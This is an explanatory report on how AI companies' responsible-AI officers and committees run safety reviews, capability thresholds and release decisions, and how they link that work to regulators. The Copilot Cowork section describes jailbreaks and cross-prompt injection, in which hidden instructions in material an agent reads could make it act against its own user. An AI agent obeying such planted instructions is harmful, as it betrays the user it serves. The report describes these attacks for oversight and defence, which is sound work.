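# How responsible-AI leaders connect internal safety review to release decisions and regulators

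## What responsible-AI leaders do and where they sit in a company

Responsible-AI leadership covers the officers, committees and teams who review AI risk inside a company and represent that work to outsiders. Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI has a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. Despite the different titles, their work overlaps. They write rules for product teams, examine models and products before launch, and advise on whether to launch or, in some companies, help decide. They also account for the result to governments and the public.

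### Basic terms

Much of the work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined them relative to the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", so a model that counted as frontier in 2023 would not count now.

A company that builds such models usually publishes a safety framework, a policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or further review. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its outputs, limiting access, or securing its weights (the learned numbers, which anyone with a copy could use to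 run the model).

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model's ability to give people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help with chemical or biological weapons that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. To reduce this risk, Anthropic uses automated filters called classifiers and exempts only trusted users from them. It also employs testers to attack the filters and pays outsiders who find ways around them.

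Other thresholds are much harder to observe. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the change. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. For example, if developers normally triple their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double the speed, they would make two years of gains in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

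No test of a single model could show whether that has happened, let alone why. In 2023 the UK government suggested that companies define thresholds through specific, testable observations, so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. But it conceded that evaluation science was probably too immature to do this reliably for every risk. Three years later, Anthropic still declines to specify in detail which evaluations will decide the matter, and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control. Somebody has to judge whether the argument is strong, which is one reason companies assign the task to a named person or body.

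These judgements help the company decide whether to release a model or product, to whom, and under what conditions. The outcome often falls between approval and refusal. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was to last six weeks and give researchers time to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei left open the possibility of a longer delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

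### Three forms of the role

At Microsoft, Chief Responsible AI Officer Natasha Crampton has a company-wide remit, and the Office of Responsible AI is the central team for the work. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* lists five functions for the office: it sets internal policy for the whole company, defines governance structures, provides resources that help teams adopt responsible-AI practices, reviews sensitive uses of AI, and helps shape public policy. The remit covers far more than frontier models, including image generators and systems that Microsoft builds to order for hospitals. The harms may be ordinary in scale, as when a flawed system affects one person's access to health care.

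Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a narrower brief, tied to a single policy. That policy deals with catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means harms on the scale of existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It handles other concerns elsewhere, for instance in its rules for users. The officer has six listed duties:

- proposing updates to the policy;
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments;
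- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy;
- overseeing implementation, including whether the work has enough resources;
- receiving and addressing reports of possible noncompliance;
- making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, as Responsible Scaling Officer. As far as is publicly known, Kaplan still holds the role. The 2026 policy describes the officer only as a designated member of staff.

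The six duties give one person a lot of power, since the officer helps to write the policy, interprets it and hears complaints about breaches of it. Anthropic has some checks on this power. Staff can take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer also go to a board member. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy together, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who elect a majority of the board.

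The officer's judgments have also changed, because applying the policy now requires assessing other companies' models and safeguards. Anthropic admits it will often know too little about these. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The rewrite of February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason was that a developer who paused alone might let those with the weakest protections set the pace. Some of its remaining promises to delay therefore depend on the competition. One applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model able to automate AI research and has clear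 evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it calls the framework voluntary (Anthropic, 2026).

Other companies give the role to a committee or to a vice-president within a larger structure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* described the Safety Advisory Group as internal safety leaders who review the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and make recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. A committee like this can draw on several kinds of expertise, but outsiders may find it harder to tell whose judgement prevailed.

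Helen King is Vice President for Responsibility at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In February 2026, she and Laurie Richardson, Google's Vice President for Trust and Safety, introduced the company's annual account of its responsible-AI practices. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) describes several layers of governance, from early research to monitoring after launch. Their titles suggest that King works within the laboratory that develops the models, while Richardson works in the wider company whose products use them.

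Meta, Amazon and xAI fit the three forms less neatly. In 2025, Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework*, Amazon its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI its *Risk Management Framework*. The table gives the arrangements in those documents.

| Company | Who carries the responsibility | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A leadership team that can approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards, after specialists have reviewed the remaining risk | Committee |
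| Amazon | A company-wide responsible-AI governance programme, into which Amazon folds its frontier framework | Company-wide remit, held by a programme |
| xAI | "Risk owners", whom the company said it intended to designate, each answerable for an identified risk | Several officers, divided by risk |

Companies revise such documents often, so later editions may differ. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and on 2 December it still listed the July version, 3.4, as current.

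### Microsoft's structure from top to bottom

Microsoft has described its internal arrangements in unusual detail, so it is a useful example of how a policy is carried out across a very large company. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees responsible-AI policies and programmes. The company's responsible-AI leaders regularly report to the committee on progress, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

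The Responsible AI Council sits below the board. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, leads it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and senior leaders hold quarterly oversight meetings with it. Its members are corporate vice-presidents from all areas of the business, including engineering and sales. Each member relies on selected division-level leaders to put policy changes into practice. The last layer is the responsible-AI champions, employees in the product groups who offer expertise and help their colleagues apply the rules day to day.

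The Office of Responsible AI works alongside this chain, writing policy and reviewing the sensitive cases. The vice-presidents and their divisions have to carry out the policy. Researchers also contribute, some through a committee called Aether (AI Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research).

Microsoft recently rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook for building and using AI. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, including researchers, engineers, security staff and policy specialists. Policy, engineering and research teams now jointly maintain the guidance that translates each requirement into engineering terms. Microsoft is also developing internal tools that collect risk assessments, test results and incident data, so that product teams and senior leaders can follow the same trends.

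Having the heads of engineering and sales on the Council is useful because divisions are more likely to follow a rule their own heads have accepted. But those heads also have products to ship. When a product group and the Office of Responsible AI disagree, the outcome depends on who has the formal power to approve or stop a release. Companies distribute these powers quite differently, and an organisation chart cannot show who holds them.

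### How the role developed

The older form of the role grew out of ethics principles and focused mainly on particular uses of AI. Microsoft commissioned a human rights impact assessment of AI in 2018 and wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019, building on principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. It also began reviewing sensitive uses in 2019, and the team responsible has since handled more than 1,900 submissions. This kind of reviewer starts with a setting and the people in it, and might ask what happens when a hospital uses the system to rank patients or a city uses it to monitor a public square. Microsoft revised the Standard in 2022 and added requirements for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) in 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes the whole programme as nearly a decade old.

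From 2023 a second strand of work developed, focused on what a model could do regardless of who used it. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy that September and promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. In October, ahead of its AI Safety Summit, the UK government set out nine processes that companies might adopt, including thresholds fixed in advance, preparations to pause, a fresh assessment of the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards are applied) and robust internal accountability. It stressed that none was mandatory. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including all seven discussed above, promised to do much of this by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable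 without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The signatories also agreed to assign internal roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for the work, which gave responsible-AI leaders something close to an international mandate, though a voluntary one. Microsoft added the newer approach to its older programme when it published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. GovAI counts eleven companies that followed Anthropic in adopting a framework, and traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act to these documents.

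### The two links

Responsible-AI leaders must get safety review findings to the people who decide on a launch while those people can still change it. They must also give government testers and regulators the evidence they need about models, and turn government requirements into instructions that engineers can follow.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI reviews sensitive uses and also helps shape public policy. Two government bodies can help examine its models under separate agreements with the company: CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, and UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic divides internal oversight and government relations between separate roles. The Responsible Scaling Officer's six listed duties all concern the company's own decisions, contracts and staff. In August 2026, Anthropic announced the senior appointment of Tino Cuéllar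 to help steer its relations with governments around the world. When the work is divided this way, what a government learns about a model depends partly on how well the two parts of the company keep each other informed.

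## How products are sorted and reviewed before launch

Large AI companies launch far more products and features than models. Many are additions to existing software, such as an assistant that drafts emails or an image generator inside a search engine. A company would struggle to examine each one as closely as a new frontier model, so review begins with sorting them. Microsoft has published the steps it follows, from the first questions a product team answers to the check of the team's evidence before release.

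### The rulebook and the first questions

Microsoft's rewritten Responsible AI Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers. The new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its staff or offers to the public. Microsoft sorts its own technology into three layers: models, platform services (the tools customers use to build their own AI systems) and finished applications. Every product must meet the core requirements for its layer. Additional scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models or agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software.

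This division lets Microsoft respond to a new risk by adding a scenario without changing the rest of the Standard. One addition is the Sensitive Interactions Policy, which covers systems that hold open-ended conversations and remember users between sessions. Teams must use techniques that prevent the system from behaving like a person and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

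A team's first task under the core requirements is to "know" its technology, which means finding out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for extra assessment. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. Factual questions suit people who are not specialists in AI risk, because an engineer who does not know whether a feature counts as high-risk will still know whether it can send messages or read medical records.

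Microsoft used a similar method to prepare for the EU AI Act's first bans, which took effect in February 2025. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), staff sent engineering teams questions designed to reveal whether a system could involve a banned practice, such as social scoring. Experts read the answers and followed up on any that were unclear. The questions stayed in the company's central workflow tool, so teams working on new systems answer them too.

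Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a filing under a voluntary international scheme, distinguishes restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses. Restricted uses face specific limits, and the Deployer Chapter now bars them outright for other companies' applications. A team with a sensitive use must notify the Office of Responsible AI. Unsupported uses are foreseeable uses that the system was not designed or tested for, or that Microsoft advises customers to avoid.

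The weak point in this arrangement is that the people who want to launch the product supply the answers. A team that overlooks or understates a capability may get lighter requirements than its product needs. Microsoft has added quality-control checks on the sorting but gives no figure for how often they catch a mistake.

### From a list of risks to evidence

The team then maps, measures and manages the risks, three steps that Microsoft takes from a framework by the US standards agency NIST. Mapping means listing what could go wrong. Microsoft keeps a central catalogue of dozens of risks, including security, privacy and psychosocial ones. For agents, engineers also work through how an attacker or a fault could make the system misuse a tool, gain permissions it should not have, or act on planted false memories.

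The level of risk determines who tests a product. Product teams attack their own ordinary products (red teaming), and reviewers use the results to assess whether the product is ready to launch. High-risk products go to the AI Red Team, which is independent of the product groups. Much of the testing is automated. In the set-up Microsoft described in 2025, one AI model plays a hostile user and another grades the resulting conversations, following instructions from human experts. Staff compare these grades with human grades and adjust the instructions accordingly.

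Microsoft's own researchers found significant gaps in the validity of common red-teaming metrics and of grading by AI models, and warned that both can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Even when a score is good, reviewers still need to check whether the test measured the right thing.

Microsoft alternated between measuring risks and managing them when it developed MAI-Image-1, one of its image generators. The development team identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. It first tested the model without external filters to learn what it could produce, then switched on filters for prompts and pictures. Next it ran a set of hostile prompts and added detectors for the borderline cases that got through. It then ran a public benchmark and finally reviewed child safety. In that review, the team noticed that a harmless prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline"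 could produce pictures of children even though the user had not asked for them. The team made the filter more sensitive, which also blocked some innocent pictures. Tests could show roughly how many pictures each setting would block, but choosing a setting required judgment, and the team accepted this loss because the possible harm was so serious.

At each release checkpoint, assessment teams reviewed the test results and the safeguards. For the successor model, MAI-Image-2, staff also examined more than 2,000 generated pictures by hand and found very few that were potentially harmful. They rated the risk as low and kept the existing safeguards.

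### When a product needs a Sensitive Uses review

A product goes to a Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any one of three criteria:

- **Legal status or life opportunities.** The system could have a consequential effect on either, for instance by deciding who gets priority for health care.
- **Serious injury.** The system could cause significant physical or psychological harm. Microsoft's example is a system that gives safety alerts in an industrial workplace.
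- **Human rights.** The system could restrict or undermine people's ability to exercise their rights, as cameras with image recognition in a public space might do to the right of assembly.

Because the criteria cover misuse, a team cannot avoid the review just by pointing to its good intentions. The criteria also give Microsoft an early sign that the law may treat a product as high-risk.

During the review, the Office of Responsible AI works with the product team on risks specific to the setting, and Microsoft's central testing teams play a larger part in the evaluation. For Copilot Health, which combines a user's health questions, medical records and wearable data, the Office and the product team identified two main risks. The system might base an answer on a poor source, or it might answer correctly but without knowing enough about the user. For example, a person who asks about calf pain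 may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight.

The team addressed the first risk by using a published framework for judging the credibility of health sources and adding answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. It addressed the second by designing the system to ask follow-up questions. Members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries took part in human evaluations. In May 2026, Microsoft released the service to selected users in the United States aged 18 and over because it had studied that group beforehand.

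### Guidance where no policy exists

Sorting products by requirements works only if the requirements already exist. In 2025, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI launched the Emerging Technologies programme to examine new capabilities whose risks formal policy may not yet address. Two examples are memory, which lets a system retain information about a user across conversations, and computer use, which lets an agent operate a computer for the user. The programme's staff give teams early guidance based on Microsoft's general AI principles. Guidance that proves useful can later become a core or scenario requirement in the Standard.

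The work began before the programme did. Microsoft reported in 2025 that its Sensitive Uses team was already using past cases and advice from researchers in 2024 to guide teams on novel risks, and that some of this guidance became internal policy. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists the memory feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, among the products that have since gone through a Sensitive Uses review. The company has also refined its policies on memory, using findings from a workshop with outside participants.

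Early guidance lets a team proceed before the company has settled its rules. But it leaves much to the advisers' judgement, because nobody can later check the product against a requirement that did not exist when they gave the advice.

### Copilot Cowork from referral to launch

Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 account. Given a task in ordinary language, it might send emails with attachments or schedule meetings. Microsoft says Cowork went through Sensitive Uses review because of its agentic capabilities, although agents do not appear in any of the three criteria. In practice, the ability to act on someone's behalf seems to trigger review, perhaps because an agent with access to a person's work account could cause several of the listed harms.

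The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team mapped the risks together. They were concerned about harmful content, inaccurate or unreliable work, and two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the system's safeguards. In a cross-prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page. Cross-prompt injection is especially troublesome for an agent that can send email, because a hidden instruction might lead it to act against its own user.

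The product team built custom tests for these risks. It reports "a higher degree of resistance" with no loss of performance, but gives no scores and does not specify the baseline, so outsiders cannot tell how often an attack still succeeds.

The safeguards are easier to assess:

- Cowork can reach only the data and functions that the user's own account can reach.
- It needs the user's explicit approval before any action that sends or changes content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions.
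- It treats outside material with caution and alerts the user to suspected injections.
- It refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics.
- It marks its output as the work of an AI, so that recipients know.

The exception in the second safeguard matters because a user who gives a broad instruction at the start may have approved actions they never pictured. The first safeguard then limits the damage, though a senior manager's account may still have access to a great deal.

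Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group of users in late March 2026 through its Frontier programme. It made Cowork generally available in June and published a document on its intended uses and limitations. Microsoft phased the release to find real-world problems and confirm that the safeguards worked before more people used the product. In its account of the case, Microsoft mentions no specific problem from those months and no resulting change, so the value of the limited phase is hard to judge.

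### A year of reviews in numbers

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. It also handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases, almost a quarter of all those submitted since 2019. More than 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases concerned agents or similar autonomous features. (A summary in the source document gives this figure for the generative AI reviews, but two other passages give it for Sensitive Uses.) Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases were custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of these custom systems were for health care and the life sciences, and about a tenth were for financial services.

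These figures show that the process is busy and that agents now make up a large part of its most sensitive work. Microsoft does not report how many launches its reviewers refused, delayed or changed, so the figures do not show how strict the process is. It is also unclear how far the two totals overlap, since a generative AI product can also be a sensitive use. Microsoft describes the 2,500 in one place as releases it assessed and in another as cases that teams submitted for guidance, so it is uncertain what was counted. The totals also exclude any products that should have been reviewed but never were.

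### Google's application reviews

Google also separates applications from models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), models go to a launch forum at Google DeepMind, while applications go through the company's launch infrastructure, central risk reviews by experts, and several forums for application launches. The description does not include the criteria for sending a product to one channel or another, so they cannot be compared with Microsoft's three triggers.

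Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, and a separate team tests new kinds of systems, such as advanced agents. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations that year. An "exercise" and an "operation" may differ greatly in size, so the totals are weak evidence of which company tests more rigorously.

Google chose safeguards much like Cowork's for an agent that performs tasks in the Chrome browser. A person must confirm payments, social media posts and the use of login credentials, and the agent can interact only with data related to its task. Google also added a second AI model that blocks actions that do not match what the user wanted.

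### Automated review at Meta

Microsoft automates the routing of products to requirements. In 2025, Meta planned to go further and automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). For years, human risk assessors had to approve an update before Meta's product teams could send it to billions of users. Under the plan, a team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and the requirements to meet. The team itself would then verify that it had met them. Humans would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default.

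Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions on products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

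Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the reporting more directly. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said in an interview reported in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He confirmed that Meta used the questionnaire, but said the system applied rules people had written in advance, for example on deleting user data. Anything the system flagged or the rules did not cover would go to a person.

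The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. If people write a rule and software applies it, people have made the general decision, but possibly without anyone looking at the particular product. That is reasonable for data deletion, where the right answer rarely changes. It is riskier when the harm depends on how a feature works with real users, which a questionnaire may not reveal. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to become experts, and that some past self-assessments had turned into box-checking. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, provided people checked it.

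In October 2025, Meta eliminated roles in its risk organisation, saying that technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu (2025), *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported that the cuts affected more than 100 people.

By March 2026, Meta had expanded its privacy review into a Risk Review programme that also covers safety and security. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, said AI does "a first pass" in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and consequential questions (Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*). The system fills in documents, scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Meta wants manual work to be the fallback instead of the default. Protti did not specify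 whether an expert checks every result or only a sample. The difference is large because Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*.

When a new AI product falls outside the existing rules, Meta refers critical decisions to senior specialists and then turns their decisions into requirements for later products. A mistake in one decision could therefore be repeated in many later reviews.

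## How capability tests become a release recommendation

Reviewers of a frontier model cannot rely on rules from earlier products as much as reviewers of ordinary products often can, because even the model's developers do not know in advance everything it can do. Reviewers therefore have to test the model, decide how much the results prove, and write a recommendation that executives can accept or reject.

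### Microsoft's first screen

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, covers every step from the first test to that written case. Microsoft's staff look for five capabilities that could threaten national security or large numbers of people: offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Microsoft added loss of control and manipulation in the revision and has not yet set thresholds for them.

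Testing begins with what Microsoft calls a leading-indicator assessment. Staff run benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, instead of testing for dangerous skills directly. A model that reasons poorly about science is unlikely to be much use to a weapons maker, so these tests let Microsoft clear weaker models with little effort. Microsoft uses a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, because a test that every strong model passes doesn't show which ones are more capable. The benchmark also needs enough questions to allow for random variation in a model's answers.

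Staff run the assessment four times: during pre-training (the first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of data), when pre-training ends, after post-training (which refines the model's skills and behaviour), and before deployment. An early warning gives Microsoft time to pause and add safeguards before the model is finished. Staff then repeat the assessment at least every six months, because new tools and further training can make an existing model more capable.

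General benchmarks can miss a model with one narrow, dangerous skill, such as one with mediocre reasoning that was trained heavily on virology. Microsoft considers these benchmarks the most useful early signal now available, but intends to move towards testing for dangerous capabilities directly.

### The fine-tuning rule in numbers

Microsoft screens every model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. It also screens models that it has substantially fine-tuned (trained further on selected data), including other companies' models. Microsoft treats fine-tuning as substantial if it takes more than a third of the computation used for the base model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

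Suppose the base model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A team that fine-tunes the model with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP triggers the assessment, but a team that uses 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not.

Outside developers often keep their training compute secret. If Microsoft does not know the figure for another company's frontier model, it sets the assessment threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This default can be too strict or too lax. If the base model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the ordinary rule would set the threshold at 10²⁵, so the default triggers an assessment at a third of that amount. If the base model took only 3 × 10²⁴, a team could use more compute for fine-tuning than the developer used for the original training without triggering an assessment.

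A larger problem is that the rule measures the amount of training but ignores its content. A team could use 1% of the base model's computing power to train on examples of successful hacking and greatly improve the skill that matters most, while staying far below the one-third threshold. Microsoft partly covers this case by repeating its deeper assessment when significant fine-tuning might affect a dangerous capability of a deployed model. But someone has to recognise that possibility, whereas applying the one-third rule takes only a simple calculation.

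### From deeper assessment to a score

Models that show frontier capabilities in the first screen get a deeper assessment. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. They may fine-tune it for the dangerous task, improve the prompts, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. Their effort should match the resources of the attacker they have in mind, because a determined attacker would try the same things.

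Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking several answers and keeping the best. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model.

For each test, Microsoft's staff record their assumptions, the method, the results and any doubts about whether the test is valid. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve qualified outsiders, who may test the model themselves or only review Microsoft's tests. The model then gets a score of low, medium, high or critical for each capability, before any allowance for safeguards. The table summarizes the upper three levels.

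| Capability | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Some help for an expert working on a known threat | Meaningful help for an expert with a new threat, or for a moderately skilled person with a known one | Meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one |
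| Cyberattacks | Automates parts of low-level attacks such as phishing | Meaningful help for people of low to medium skill with highly disruptive attacks | Meaningful help for low-skilled people in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new methods for experts against hardened targets |
| Autonomy | Does a few hours' work but needs human help with complex errors | Does several days' work and corrects its own errors, or does most coding at expert level | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the human cost |

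Microsoft can deploy a model under its ordinary rules if the model scores low or medium. A model that scores high or critical first needs further review and stronger safeguards, so the line between medium and high is important. For weapons, that line can depend on whether the model provides "some assistance" or "meaningful uplift". Microsoft defined its thresholds in words because it wanted flexibility while the science is still developing, but this means two careful assessors could disagree about the same results.

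Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing does not prove that the risk is high, since making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

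### Safeguards, a second score and the recommendation

The first score determines how tightly Microsoft secures the model. For a high score, Microsoft encrypts the weights, restricts access to them and aims to protect them from most cybercrime groups and insiders. For a critical score, it expects to need measures such as tamper-resistant workstations, but concedes that security practices must improve before they can protect such models. Staff also add safety measures, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring for abuse or releasing it first to trusted users.

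They then evaluate the model again. If it still scores high or critical, they add more safeguards and repeat the process. If Microsoft identifies a risk that it cannot reduce enough, it has committed to pause development and deployment until better methods exist.

If the second score is low or medium, staff write a recommendation in which they must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk, and that the safeguards and documentation will allow a secure and trustworthy deployment. The recommendation goes to executive officers with the evidence for both scores. The officers must also be satisfied that staff made a good-faith attempt to discover the model's full capabilities. This duty is sensible because executives are unlikely to rerun the tests, and a low score is weak evidence if nobody tried hard to raise it.

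Benefits appear only in the second part of the case, and Microsoft gives no method for weighing them. Both a model that speeds up drug discovery and one that gives Microsoft a cheaper chatbot could pass, but the framework does not specify how much more residual risk the first would justify.

### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's staff write one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before release. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented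 route to such harm, and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI dropped its low and medium levels because it had not used them in its work.

The Capabilities Report begins with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses. It treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. The Safety Advisory Group can then conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might include laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

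For the Safeguards Report, staff list the ways severe harm could happen and match each one with safeguards. They also report how effective the safeguards are, how much risk remains and what the evidence does not cover. To show that monitoring works, for example, they might measure how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered jailbreak, or how many accounts a hostile tester can create before someone notices. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or call for different safeguards or conditions.

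This method differs from Microsoft's second score. A model that refuses every question about weapons will do badly on a weapons test, but an attacker who gets past the refusals can still use all of the model's knowledge. Under Microsoft's definition, a model that refuses such questions is low risk. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the safeguarded model and now calls that approach "flawed". Microsoft's second score could still be informative if testers attack the safeguards hard enough, but the framework does not specify how hard they must try.

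The 2025 edition still governs OpenAI's decisions. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert advice.

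OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. It planned to continue developing the model under those controls. The framework is stricter for a model that has reached the Critical cyber threshold, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. But OpenAI had only been unable to rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and the framework does not specify what the company must do in that case. OpenAI did not say whether it had specified the Critical standards. The tests clearly changed what its staff could do with the model, but it is hard to tell whether the restrictions went as far as the framework required.

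### Google's rules for accepting risk

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts more emphasis on the conditions for accepting a risk. Version 3.1, published in April, is the latest version listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*. Google's main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels for significant but not severe harm. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next assessment.

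Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It fully reassesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities or much better performance, and if the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. What happens next depends on the result:

- **No level reached.** Google accepts the risk of further development and deployment.
- **A misuse level reached.** Google must have adequate security for the weights. Before an external release, it must also judge that safeguards have reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level.
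- **An AI research level reached.** The same conditions apply, but Google must also assess safeguards before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. A model used that way could cause harm without ever leaving the company.

If a model has reached a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the severe risks are now acceptable. For misuse, the argument can rest on how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have attempted that kind of misuse before.

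Google may skip the capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers. The responsible internal body must first find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a tracked or critical level. For a critical level, that finding needs a safety case. Relying on the small number of users to limit harm is reasonable if the testers are trustworthy and their access is secure. The exemption also lets Google gather outside evidence earlier than it could if it always had to test first. However, a series of small releases could reach many people before Google has measured what the model can do, and Google gives no maximum number of testers.

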